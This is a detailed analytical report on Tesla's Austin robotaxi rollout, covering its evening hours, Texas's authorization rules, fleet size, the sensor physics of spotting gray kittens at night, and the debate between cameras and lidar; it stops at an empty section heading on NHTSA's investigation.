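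In October, Musk extended the Austin service by an hour, to 11 p.m., and wrote that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. A small gray animal on dark asphalt is harder to detect than a pedestrian or a parked car, so the remark doesn't mean that the May rides were reckless. But if darkness was still limiting the hours five months later, the May evening service had not validated the software across "diverse lighting conditions", contrary to Teslarati's claim.

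Teslarati's claim that longer hours raise the use of each car is better supported. A car that runs from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. is available for nine hours, and one that runs until 10 p.m. is available for sixteen, or 78% longer. There was probably demand too, because Reuters reported in June that customers in Austin sometimes waited more than 30 minutes.

The gain depends on what the cars did after 3 p.m. before the change. If Tesla parked them, each one gained several working hours. If they kept running as robotaxis with an employee on board as a monitor, they gained no hours, and Tesla saved only the cost of the monitor. Nobody has reported which Tesla did. It is therefore also unclear whether the change lets Tesla collect more training data, as Teslarati says, since a monitored car records the same streets.

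The prediction that success in Texas could speed up approval elsewhere did badly. Teslarati listed Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas as planned for the first half of 2026. According to Tesla North (2026), Tesla had already withdrawn those dates by its first-quarter results in April, about two weeks before the Teslarati article, and now wrote only of "preparations underway".

The later record is mixed. Tesla removed the monitors in Miami in July, but Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, allowed it only 10 of the 5,000 cars it had requested, according to The Next Web. No evidence links either outcome to the evening rides in Austin. Teslarati wrote that regulators often demand evidence from both day and night, but it did not name any regulator waiting for such evidence from Tesla.

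### Whose permission Tesla needed

Tesla did not need a new permit to run unsupervised cars on the evening of 4 May. It already held a state ride-hailing permit, valid until 6 August 2026, that allowed robotaxis with or without a safety driver, according to CBT News' *Texas clears Tesla for statewide robotaxi ride-hailing*. Texas would soon require a separate authorization for driverless vehicles, but the deadline was more than three weeks away.

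The new requirement comes from the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, which took effect on 1 September 2025. A company may not carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver unless the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has authorized it. Each day of violation is a separate offense. But the law gave companies until 28 May 2026 to comply, the 90th day after the state's detailed rules took effect on 27 February.

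The Texas DMV was already accepting applications for authorization by 21 April, as its *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026) announced. Tesla received its authorization on 14 May, ten days after the first reported evening rides, according to a copy of the state record in Platform Aeronaut's *Tesla Robotaxi* (2026).

The authorization depends largely on what the company declares. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists the statements an applicant must make, including that its vehicles carry a recording device, are insured, can obey traffic law, and can reach a safe stop if the driving system fails. The applicant must also certify that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The DMV must approve the application if it is complete. It charges no fee and requires no driving test, and the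 authorization does not expire.

When the Texas DMV was writing its automated vehicle rules in 2025, Dallas urged it to require each company's crash history, and Austin asked it to make companies report major changes to their operational design domain. In *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), the department replied that the law gave it no power to demand either. The cities can't impose such rules themselves, because the law bars them from regulating how automated vehicles operate.

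Senate Bill 2807 includes "time-of-day restrictions" in its definition of the operational design domain, but it doesn't set any or require a company to have them approved. In Texas the company chooses the conditions that make up the domain, so Teslarati was wrong to describe them as those in which a system "is approved to operate safely". Tesla could therefore have made the same change after 28 May without asking the state, and the approaching deadline does not explain why it acted when it did.

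One provision indirectly affects evening service by requiring the plan for emergency crews to explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating. A company that runs its cars later must therefore keep a specialist on duty later. The specialist doesn't have to watch the road, and the law doesn't limit how many cars each one may handle.

The law defines a "human driver" as a person inside the vehicle who controls at least part of the driving. Austin asked whether the rules also covered remotely driven cars, and the DMV answered that a remote operator does not meet this definition. The state therefore considers a car with nobody on board driverless even while an employee steers it from an office.

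If the Texas DMV finds that a vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, it can begin a process to suspend the authorization or restrict how the vehicle operates. The restrictions could presumably include a ban on night driving. The department first has to notify the company and give it a reasonable period to fix the problem.

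## How slowly the service area and fleet grew, and Tesla's safety explanation

Texas did not limit Tesla's hours, service area or fleet, so Tesla decided how fast to expand in Austin. By June 2026, after a year of service, it had enlarged the area at least 24-fold but had only about 50 cars in the city. In one week of late May, observers saw about 14 of them driving without a monitor. The evening rides began on 4 May, during a seven-month period when Tesla did not change the service area's outer boundary.

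### Five enlargements in a year

Tesla started with a service area of about 20 square miles, according to Electrek. It expanded the area four times by the end of October 2025 and a fifth time in June 2026, according to CleanTechnica, which took the dates from Teslarati.

| From | Area in square miles | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | About 20 | Launch |
| July 2025 | About 40 (estimate) | About 100% |
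| Early August 2025 | About 85 (estimate) | About 100% |
| Late August 2025 | 173 | About 100% |
| 26 October 2025 | 243 | 40% |
| 3 June 2026 | At least 486 | More than 100% |

The two estimates assume that the area roughly doubled each time, as Electrek's *Tesla expands ‘Robotaxi’ to entire Austin metro* (2026) says it did. Doubling 20 square miles three times gives 160, close to the 173 that Tesla gave for late August, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Robotaxi Service Area in Austin Ahead of Public Launch* (2025). The October figure comes from Tesla North's *Tesla Expands Austin Robotaxi Geofence by Nearly 50%* (2025).

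The size of the June 2026 zone is the least certain. Tesla North's *Tesla Unsupervised Robotaxis Hit All of Austin in Massive Expansion* (2026) reports that the expansion more than doubled the zone, which would make it at least 486 square miles. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service to the entire Austin Metro Area* puts it at over 4,000. The official Austin metropolitan area covers five counties and a little over 4,000 square miles, so Tesla Oracle may have taken Tesla's phrase "entire Austin Metro area" literally. The smaller figure is more likely, because "more than doubled" would be an odd way to describe a 16-fold increase.

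The driverless cars' service area grew even more, because Tesla had previously kept them to a small part of South Austin. The expansion added risk, since the new zone included Interstate 35 and the airport, and a car with no monitor has to handle every road inside the boundary. Electrek is right that a larger zone needs no extra cars, but it dismissed the change as "drawing a bigger box on a map".

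### Why the counts of driverless cars disagree

Tesla did not publish the size of its Austin fleet in 2025. When Tesla enlarged the service area that October, Briefly's *Tesla expands Robotaxi geofence, but not the garage* pointed out that the fleet needed to grow along with it. Most counts for 2026 come from Robotaxi Tracker, through news sites that often don't explain which cars a number covers.

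The table combines counts from Axios and Electrek in April, Basenor and CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) in early and mid-May, and Carscoops in late May. The registration figure is from Bloomberg.

| Date in 2026 | Austin | All of Texas | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | "A few" | "A few" | Tesla's own description |
| 21 April | About 12 | Not given | Driverless cars in service |
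| Late April | 19 | 25 | Every car verified so far |
| 3 May | 21 | 32 | Probably every car verified so far |
| 4 May | 25 | 36 | Probably every car verified so far |
| 13 May | 27 | 39 | Probably every car verified so far |
| Late May | 14 | 20 | Cars seen in the past seven days |
| 28 May | Not given | 42 | Cars registered with the state |

A cumulative count includes every car ever verified as running without a monitor, even if Tesla has since parked it. An active count includes only cars seen recently, so it falls when Tesla keeps cars in the depot or when fewer people send in sightings.

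The counts also cover different areas. Electrek's 25 in late April covered all of Texas, while Basenor's 25 on 4 May covered only Austin. The 20 that several sites reported in early June was probably a Texas total, since Carscoops had just split the same number into 14 cars in Austin and three each in Dallas and Houston. Electrek's June article assigned all 20 to Austin but wrote of "roughly 14" a paragraph later. CleanTechnica also took a figure of 20 for Austin from the site on 3 June. That was either the same mistake or a real increase of six cars within days.

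The number of driverless cars in daily use may have fallen, but Electrek's figures can't establish that. Electrek compared a cumulative count with an active one when it concluded that the fleet had shrunk from a peak of 25 to 20, and the cumulative count had already passed 25 by early May.

Tesla's Austin fleet, including monitored cars, barely changed in size during the spring. In late April the tracker listed 165 active Teslas across all regions, and subtracting 107 in the San Francisco Bay Area and six in Dallas and Houston leaves 52 in Austin. The tracker listed 48 cars carrying riders in Austin on 13 May, and city officials put the number at roughly 50 in a presentation that Reuters cited in June. Tesla was therefore mostly taking monitors out of cars it already had, as Elluswamy had said in January it would.

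### Fifty Teslas, 250 Waymos and the wait for a ride

According to the same presentation, Waymo had more than 250 cars in Austin, five times Tesla's fleet. Waymo also operated in a smaller area, about 90 square miles in August 2025, according to Carscoops. If that area hadn't changed by June 2026, Waymo had 2.8 cars per square mile that month and Tesla had about 0.1.

The density of idle cars determines how far away the nearest one is. If they sit at random points, the mean straight-line distance to the nearest one, in miles, is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of idle cars per square mile. Doubling the service area without adding cars therefore increases that distance by about 41%.

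The driving times in the table are calculated from the distances, assuming a route 30% longer than a straight line and an average speed of 15 mph. The last column gives the chance that the nearest free car is more than 30 minutes away. If free cars are scattered at random, the chance that the nearest one is more than *k* times the mean distance away is e^(−πk²/4).

| Case | Free cars | Square miles | Mean distance | Mean drive | Over 30 minutes |
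|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, whole fleet free | 48 | 243 | 1.1 miles | 6 minutes | Under 1% |
| June, whole fleet free | 50 | 486 | 1.6 miles | 8 minutes | Under 1% |
| June, driverless cars only | 14 | 486 | 2.9 miles | 15 minutes | 5% |
| May, five cars free | 5 | 243 | 3.5 miles | 18 minutes | 12% |
| June, five cars free | 5 | 486 | 4.9 miles | 26 minutes | 34% |
| Waymo, whole fleet free | 250 | 90 | 0.3 miles | 2 minutes | Under 1% |

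Reuters reported the waits of more than 30 minutes just after the service area grew in June, so they mostly reflect the older, smaller zone. Distance alone can't explain them, because if the whole fleet had been free in May, the nearest car would have been about six minutes away. Most of the cars must have been busy, charging or off duty. If only five had been free, about one customer in eight would have waited more than 30 minutes.

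The June enlargement probably made waits longer. With five free cars in the larger zone, a third of customers would wait more than 30 minutes. If the zone really covered 4,000 square miles, the average wait would be about 44 minutes even with all 14 driverless cars free. Real waits are probably somewhat shorter than the model's estimates, since cars and customers gather in the busier parts of a city.

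### The targets Tesla missed

Musk had predicted a far larger service. In July 2025 he said the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and reach half the US population by the end of that year, according to Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026). Bloomberg reported that in the fall he forecast 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of December, before lowering expectations. Five months after that deadline, Austin had about a tenth of that number.

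In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla was operating 500 robotaxis across Austin and San Francisco, according to Fortune. That is three times the tracker's total for late April. Both numbers could be right, because the tracker misses cars and Electrek wrote that the tracker's total had been falling since the start of the year. But most of the cars were in California, where a human driver sat behind the wheel.

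Tesla also promised to open in seven more cities by the end of June 2026. Electrek (2026) reported on 22 April that Tesla seemed to have delayed all of these launches except Dallas and Houston. In late July Tesla had driverless cars in six cities, all in Texas or Florida, so it had missed the deadline in at least Phoenix and Las Vegas.

By then Musk had become more cautious. In April he hoped for "a dozen or so states" by the end of 2026, and several Wall Street analysts said the rollout was going more slowly than expected, according to Reuters' *Musk sounds cautious tone on robotaxis amid slower-than-expected rollout* (2026). Barclays wrote in July that investors had expected Tesla to be able to expand faster than its rivals.

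### Tesla's case for a small fleet

Tesla attributes the slow pace to safety. In October 2025, Musk said the company should be "actually paranoid about deployment" because a single accident would make headlines worldwide, according to the Star-Telegram. On a call in January, he again described the approach as very cautious, and Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said the fleet was still in an early phase with a lot of testing.

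In April, Musk said "rigorous validation" was limiting expansion (Alvarez, 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). He also said it would be wrong to deploy the service at very large scale while Tesla knew of software changes that would make it safer. Those changes were to come in FSD version 15, a complete overhaul that he expected by the end of 2026 or early 2027.

In July he also cited the threat from regulators. He said that tens of thousands of people die on US roads each year with little press coverage, but that regulators would "immediately clamp down" if a robotaxi injured even one person, according to the transcript on AllMind. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, is a precedent. One of its cars struck and injured a pedestrian in California in 2023. The state suspended Cruise's permit and GM eventually closed the business, as Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits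 and Stalled Rides* (2026) recounts.

A hypothetical example shows the argument at its strongest. Suppose the software causes one serious crash per million miles and each car drives 100 miles a day. In a month, a fleet of 20 cars would drive 60,000 miles and have about a 6% chance of a serious crash, while a fleet of 500 would drive 1.5 million miles and have a 78% chance. If version 15 made such crashes ten times rarer, the larger fleet's monthly chance would fall to 14%.

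If one crash can end the program, it makes sense to wait for the better software. Waiting also costs Tesla little, because Musk did not expect much revenue from the service in 2026. The argument holds even if version 14 is already significantly safer than a human driver, as Musk said in April.

Fear of a clampdown can't by itself explain Tesla's small fleet, because Waymo could also lose its permits after a bad crash, and it had registered 577 vehicles in Texas to Tesla's 42. Reuters reported that Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March, so it had far better grounds for confidence in its software. Tesla's argument works only if Tesla was much less confident in its own software, which is close to what its critics say.

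An investor asked in April why Tesla did not deploy thousands of cars to speed up validation. Elluswamy answered that Tesla was enlarging its test fleet and also learning from customers' cars, which had driven almost 10 billion miles on FSD. When a driver intervenes, his team simulates what would have happened without the intervention. This is a reasonable way to look for crash risks, but it is less useful for learning how an empty car handles a pickup or a blocked street, because an owner at the wheel usually sorts out such problems without thinking about it.

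Musk weakened the safety explanation near the end of the April call. He said that much of what limited wider deployment was "not safety issues but convenience issues", mainly cars that became too cautious and got stuck. He described cars that would not cross railroad tracks, waited at a light that never changed, or kept circling the block because construction had closed the road they needed to turn onto.

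In July he again named reliability as "the only thing really constraining our growth". The two statements are compatible if reliability includes not getting stuck, but then growth is slow partly because of concerns about service quality, not only about injuries.

### Other explanations for the slow growth

Many critics think the software isn't good enough. On DSHR's Blog (2026), David Rosenthal quotes Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, who calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as a normal driver, even with monitors on board. Rosenthal thinks taxi drivers are the fairer comparison and calculates that the robotaxis crashed six times as often as they do. Axios' Joann Muller makes the milder claim that Tesla started in Houston with two cars because it still had to perfect its technology.

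Some older evidence was much worse. According to Fortune, Elias Martinez's tracking site showed in July 2025 that owners made a critical intervention about every 340 miles. If the driverless cars still failed that often, they would have had more than 1,100 such failures in the 380,000 miles Tesla had reported by July 2026. Not all of them would have ended in crashes, but outsiders would very likely have noticed many of those that did. The software must have improved a great deal, though it could still be too unreliable for a fleet of hundreds.

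A reader named Donald, commenting on Electrek's June article, suggested another theory, that each car probably has its own remote monitor, so Tesla can run only as many cars as it has monitors. The only evidence for this is the small fleet itself, and Tesla told Senator Markey that its staff respond to a queue of requests.

Even if Donald is right, the cost of remote monitors is a poor explanation for such a small fleet. Tesla was already paying an employee to ride in each of about 30 cars in Austin, as well as drivers in the Bay Area, and one remote monitor per car should cost roughly the same. That expense would make a fleet of thousands unprofitable, but it would not stop Tesla from running 50 driverless cars instead of 14.

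Tesla may also lack the depots, chargers and local staff for a larger fleet. Taneja came closest to saying this in July, when he said the company was still working out problems "on the operations front" and wanted to do so with a small fleet. Stuck cars add to the work because someone has to guide or collect them. Tesla had submitted plans for its first charging station reserved for robotaxis, which suggests it expected to need more capacity.

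The best available evidence is how much each car was used. Particle's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Fleet Reaches 25 Vehicles in Texas* reports that in late April the driverless cars were active less than 30% of the time. Short operating hours, rather than a shortage of staff or chargers, probably explain much of that low figure. Most of the cars were in Austin, where driverless rides still ended in mid-afternoon, and a car that worked from 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. could be active for at most 38% of the day. In late May observers saw only 20 driverless cars in a week, although Tesla had registered 42. The other 22 may have been waiting for staff, under repair or unseen.

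Regulation explains little of the slow growth in Austin, because Texas doesn't let its cities regulate driverless cars and the state did not cap the fleet. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, said in July that the company expands city by city because the rules differ. TeslaMagz's *Tesla expands unsupervised Robotaxi reach to entire Austin region* reports that Elluswamy has called the difference between supervised and unsupervised driving "primarily legal, not technical". But if the remaining obstacles had been legal, Tesla could have removed the monitors from every car in Austin.

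Tesla could settle most of this by publishing three numbers. The distance between serious interventions would show whether the software is ready for a larger fleet. The number of remote staff per car on duty would test Donald's theory. The hours each car spends parked while customers are waiting would show whether Tesla is short of depots or local staff.

### How well the evening hours fit

Tesla kept the service area fixed when it added evening hours in May. This fits its safety explanation in one respect, because Tesla already had experience of those streets at night, and changing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new problem.

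But a company that mainly fears a single serious crash should also want to limit the miles its cars drive, and longer hours add miles. Tesla also converted more cars at about the same time and opened the whole metropolitan area a month later, long before version 15 was finished. Tesla was probably relying on the small fleet to limit its total risk, and was willing to loosen other limits, such as those on hours and area.

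The change implies that Tesla was confident in its cars, but that may have been because there were so few. Tesla could have expected a couple of dozen cars to get through the spring without a serious crash and still have expected one from a fleet of hundreds.

Evening hours are also consistent with a shortage of depots, because the same cars, parking spaces and chargers can serve more customers if the cars run longer. They are less consistent with a shortage of staff, since someone has to work the extra shift. If Tesla was short of workstations for remote monitors, a second shift could use the same desks, but if the monitors' wages were the problem, an evening hour would cost at least as much as a morning one.

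Longer hours also increase driverless miles, Tesla's preferred measure of the service. In July an analyst asked why the fleet was still in the dozens, and Elluswamy answered that Tesla tracks driverless miles more than vehicles. He said those miles had grown by at least 10% a week since the start of the year. Growth of 10% a week multiplies the total about elevenfold in 25 weeks, and Tesla can achieve part of that by running each car for more hours. That makes sense for efficiency, but customers at busy times still need a free car nearby.

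Version 15 began to reach some owners in late November 2026, according to a news item published alongside Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi’s slow rollout gets explanation from Elon Musk*. It offers a test of the safety explanation because, if validation was the main obstacle, Tesla should add cars quickly once it has finished and tested the new version. Electrek is skeptical because Musk had tied growth to earlier software updates, and the growth did not follow.

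## Why driving after dark is harder for a car that relies on cameras

Tesla's robotaxi has no lidar or radar, so it depends on its cameras to find objects in the road. Unlike those sensors, which send out their own signals, a camera needs light from the sky, streetlights or headlights to detect an object, and it gets far less of that light after sunset.

### From photons to a missed animal

A dim picture is grainier than a bright one, even if the camera's sensor is perfect, because light arrives at random in particles called photons. Each pixel in the sensor measures light by turning the photons that hit it during a short exposure into electric charge. A pixel that collects 100 photons on average may collect 93 in one frame and 108 in the next. The typical size of this fluctuation, known as shot noise, is the square root of the average count. For 100 photons it is 10, or 10%, and for 10,000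 it is 100, or 1%.

The software can detect an animal only if the animal looks different from the road. Contrast, C, is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the background's brightness. Suppose that asphalt reflects 12% of the light and a gray cat reflects 14%. The contrast is then 0.02 / 0.12, or about 0.17. If a pixel collects N photons from the road, a pixel on the cat collects about C × N more, and the noise is about √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore roughly C√N.

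In good light, with 10,000 photons from the road, the cat adds about 1,700. The noise is 100, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 17 and the cat stands out clearly. In low light, with 100 photons from the road, the cat adds 17 and the noise is 10, so the ratio falls to 1.7. A single pixel of the cat then looks much like a random flicker in the asphalt. Reliable detection takes a ratio of about 5, according to a common rule of thumb from the physicist Albert Rose.

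| Animal on asphalt | Light it reflects | Contrast | Ratio at 10,000 photons | Ratio at 100 photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | 14% | 0.17 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Black | 3% | 0.75 (darker) | 75 | 7.5 |
| Tan | 24% | 1.0 | 100 | 10 |

A black cat is easier to detect than a gray one here because detection depends on how much the animal differs from the road. Cats' eyes also reflect headlights strongly, which helps if the cat is facing the car but not if it is crossing side-on.

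A camera can collect more photons by exposing each frame for longer. Increasing the exposure from 5 to 30 milliseconds collects six times as many and improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 2.4. But a cat running at 5 meters per second covers 15 centimeters in 30 milliseconds, more than half the length of a kitten, so its image blurs into the road and the contrast drops. A camera that takes 30 frames a second also can't expose any of them for longer than 33 milliseconds.

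Some of the light from oncoming headlights scatters in the windshield and lens and spreads a veil over the picture. The veil adds the same number of photons to the gray cat and to the road, so the difference between them stays the same while the noise grows. If the veil is nine times as bright as the road, the cat's contrast falls from 0.17 to 0.017, and in dim light the ratio of that difference to the noise falls from 1.7 to about 0.5. A lamp that shines straight into the lens can also fill some pixels, so they record only white.

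A low sun has the same effect. The hours Tesla added on 4 May include the last ones before sunset as well as any after it. Near sunset, a car heading west has the sun in its front cameras, so evening driving is harder than midday driving even before it gets dark.

### How much road the car needs

A car at 40 mph travels 17.9 meters per second. If half a second passes between the light reaching the camera and the brakes taking hold, the car covers 8.9 meters. Braking at 7 meters per second squared, a hard stop on dry asphalt, takes another 22.8 meters (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), so the car needs about 32 meters to stop.

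| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m | 9 m | 15 m |
| 40 mph | 9 m | 23 m | 32 m |
| 50 mph | 11 m | 36 m | 47 m |
| 65 mph | 15 m | 60 m | 75 m |

Low-beam headlights typically light up a dark obstacle at 50 to 100 meters, depending on the lamps and which side of the road the obstacle is on. At 40 mph, a car can stop with at least 18 meters to spare. At 65 mph, that margin disappears with weaker lamps, which is one reason night driving is a bigger step on highways than on city streets.

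The margin is smaller for a kitten than for a person. When headlights are the only light, doubling the distance cuts the light falling on the animal to a quarter, and the animal also covers a quarter as many pixels. The camera therefore collects a sixteenth as many photons from it, and the signal-to-noise ratio for the whole animal drops to a quarter. Software that can detect the animal at half the signal-to-noise ratio gains only about 41% in range. Streetlights help a lot because they light the animal equally well however far away the car is.

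None of this matters much if the animal runs out from behind a parked car 10 meters ahead. At 40 mph, the robotaxi would cover that distance in 0.56 seconds, having barely begun to brake. It could stop in time only if it were already driving below about 20 mph.

### Musk on kittens and photon counts

In a post dated 3 October 2026, when Tesla moved its Austin closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., Musk wrote that the main problem Tesla was working on was how to avoid hitting pets that are hard to see after dark. "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark," he added. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reproduced the post.

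Musk answered one reply by saying that visible-light cameras "can see very well in the dark" as long as "the AI is doing the photon count", Potter reported. Tesla is more cautious in its Cybercab manual, where it warns that unlit or poorly lit roads at night limit what the cameras can capture accurately, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal.

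*Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* (Popa, 2026) went a little further than Musk did. Musk described a problem that Tesla was still working on, and he gave no figure for how often the cars miss an animal. They probably miss some, since the problem is still limiting the service's hours.

A better objection is that the street is no darker at 11 p.m. than at 10, because the sun was setting in Austin just after 7. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, took this point from Electrek and doubted that Musk was giving his real reason. The point about the light is correct, but each extra hour adds miles in the dark, and the number of animals the fleet hits depends on those miles. Closing at 11 instead of 10 lengthened the time after sunset from about 2 hours 50 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, or by 35%. A company worried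 about pets could reasonably limit its hours after dark. Tesla's choice of 11 rather than midnight is still unexplained, and staffing may have mattered as much as the risk to animals.

Musk's two posts seem to contradict each other, since he describes pets as hard to see in one and says the camera sees very well in the other. Potter reads the reply as describing what the software could achieve under ideal conditions, not how the Austin cars perform. Both posts could also be true if the sensor captures enough light to reveal the kitten but the software fails to recognize it.

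### What raw data and averaging can recover

According to Teslarati, Musk had already said on an earnings call that Tesla would use direct photon counting to deal with bright sunlight and the darkest conditions at night. Ordinary camera sensors don't register photons one by one, so the phrase most likely means that Tesla's neural network receives the raw numbers from the sensor instead of a finished picture.

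Using raw camera data can preserve faint differences in brightness. Cameras normally pass the raw numbers through an image processor that smooths and compresses them to suit human eyes. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 photons and the processor divides that range into 256 equal steps, each 39 photons wide. The 17 extra photons from the gray cat are then mostly lost within one step. With 4,096 steps, common in raw data, each step is about 2.4 photons wide and the difference remains. Real processors use narrower steps in the dark parts of a picture, so they lose less than this example suggests. Raw data also helps with glare, because the software can look for small differences in the bright part of the picture before the processor flattens them, though it can't recover anything from a pixel that is completely full.

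But using raw data doesn't reduce shot noise, because the randomness is in the light itself. With 100 photons, the ratio for one pixel stays at 1.7 however the software reads it. Averaging measurements improves the ratio by a factor of the square root of the number of measurements.

Averaging nine frames would raise the ratio from 1.7 to 5. At 30 frames a second, that takes 0.3 seconds. A car at 40 mph travels 5.4 meters in that time, so its total stopping distance grows from 32 to about 37 meters. Restoring the daylight ratio of 17 would take 100 frames, or more than three seconds, and the car would travel 60 meters. The software also has to line up the frames while both the car and the cat are moving.

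Averaging neighboring pixels reduces noise without adding delay. At the stopping distance of 32 meters, a kitten 25 centimeters long and 15 centimeters tall fits in a box of about 22 by 13 pixels on a camera with 50 pixels per degree. If its body fills 200 of those pixels, averaging them raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.7 to about 24. At one photon per pixel, as might happen on a road with almost no light, averaging raises the ratio to only 2.4, and the sensor's own electronic noise would lower it further.

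So Musk's reply is physically plausible for a street with some lighting, because the picture contains enough photons to show that something gray is there. But the calculation omits everything else on the road that is slightly lighter or darker than asphalt. Oil stains, repair patches, plastic bags and shadows can all have a contrast of 0.17, and averaging makes them stand out just as well as the kitten. The software still has to distinguish an animal from these other gray patches. The car may be hit from behind if it brakes for too many stains, and it may run over a pet if it ignores too many gray patches.

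A neural network learns such distinctions from examples, and Tesla probably has far fewer recordings of gray kittens at night than of pedestrians or cars. Recognition therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than low light on Austin's lit streets. That would also explain Musk's two posts, though he did not describe the problem this way.

Tesla has data that could help settle this. On 22 July 2025, it gave NHTSA a presentation on direct photon counting. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla wrote that the material included data points captured in low visibility, and asked the agency to keep it from the public because competitors could benefit. Such requests are normal, but outsiders are left with a physical argument for photon counting and no published measurement of how well it works on a dark road.

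### The case for lidar and radar

Lambert argues that Tesla's choice of sensors created the kitten problem. He writes that low light and low contrast are the "textbook weakness of cameras" and that lidar and radar handle both. Lidar lights the road with its own laser pulses, so it can measure the distance and shape of objects by day or night.

The argument for lidar is strong in the case of a gray cat on gray asphalt, because lidar can detect the cat by its height above the road even if the two are equally bright. Even a kitten is 15 centimeters tall. Detection is limited by how many pulses hit the animal. If a lidar sends out pulses 0.1 degrees apart, they land 5.6 centimeters apart at 32 meters, so about a dozen hit the kitten. At 60 meters only three or four do, and those reflections could as easily come from a piece of litter. The software still has to recognize the object, as it would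 with a camera, but it has data showing that something solid of a certain height is at a certain distance.

Radar is much less useful for detecting kittens, because a small animal returns a weak echo that is hard to separate from the road's echo when the animal is close to the ground. Radar works best for detecting vehicles and measuring their speed through glare, fog and dust. Tangermann wrote that lidar and radar could "certainly" pick up kittens of any shade, which is too confident for lidar at long range and for radar at almost any range.

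Waymo's newest cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, and its fleet of roughly 4,000 runs around the clock, according to Popa. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* illustrates the contrast with a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab on the same dark, wet street in Austin. The Waymo builds a detailed 3D model from its laser and radar returns, while the Tesla has only eight cameras. Waymo's all-night service is good evidence that its mix of sensors works after dark, but lidar may not be the only reason, since Waymo has also driven far more miles without anyone at the wheel.

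A Waymo robotaxi killed a cat in San Francisco late on a Monday night in October 2025. The cat, KitKat, was the mascot of Randa's Market on 16th Street, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk speaks out after beloved San Francisco bodega cat is killed*. Waymo told Gizmodo that its car had stopped to pick up passengers and that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

If Waymo's account is right, darkness had little to do with KitKat's death. A sensor on the roof or bumper can't detect an animal under the floor, by day or by night. A sensor facing the ground beneath the car might have saved KitKat, as might software that remembers an animal has gone under and waits for it to come out. The case shows that lidar doesn't prevent every pet death, but it is a poor argument against using lidar to detect a kitten 30 meters ahead. One death also can't show whether Waymo hits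 more or fewer cats per mile than Tesla, whose robotaxi struck a dog in Austin in September 2025.

The day after the news broke, Musk said that "many pets will be saved" by autonomous vehicles. That may be true of both companies' cars if they react faster than people do, but his remark doesn't address which sensors would save the most pets.

Popa lists three reasons Musk has given for rejecting lidar: he called it a fool's errand in 2019 and a seductive local maximum in 2022, and in August 2025 he said that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention". He means that the sensors can disagree and the software may then use the wrong one. Engineers do have to deal with such conflicts, but a disagreement is also a useful warning that a car with only cameras doesn't get. If lidar detects an object that the cameras miss, the car can slow down until it has more information.

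He has also compared cameras to human eyes, which are all that people need to drive. This sets a low standard at night, because people also drive badly in the dark. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the US happen at night.

Cost used to be a better argument for leaving lidar out. The electric-car maker Rivian now puts the price of a lidar sensor at "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle, Potter reported, which is little for a robotaxi that earns money all day. Dmitri Dolgov, who helps run Waymo, argues that the safety of camera-only systems levels off too early, no matter how many miles or how much training they get. He has a commercial interest in saying so, as Musk has in saying the opposite, and neither has published a test of the same car with and without lidar. A bill in New Jersey would require robotaxis to have two kinds of sensor besides cameras, without waiting for such a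 test.

### Tests with pedestrians in the dark

Crash data from ordinary cars give some idea of how much darkness matters. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that insurers fund, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system hit pedestrians 27% less often overall, but she found no difference on dark roads without streetlights.

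The institute followed this with a track test, published in January 2025. Researchers drove a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 25 mph toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black or reflective clothing. The Honda hit it in 84% of the runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it only once.

The Subaru uses two forward-facing cameras and no radar, whereas the Honda and the Mazda combine a camera with radar. A camera system can therefore do well in the dark at 25 mph, and adding radar doesn't guarantee a good result. More light reaching the sensor doesn't always help either. Reflective clothing made the dummy brighter but made the Honda and the Mazda worse at avoiding it, presumably because their software doesn't recognize a few bright strips as a person.

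These results don't transfer directly to Tesla's robotaxi, because the three cars use much simpler software, which only brakes in an emergency, and a dummy is far larger than a cat. A similar test of the robotaxi, with dummies of a child and a small animal, would be cheap, and the public would learn more from it than from either side's arguments about sensors.

### NHTSA's investigation of reduced visibility

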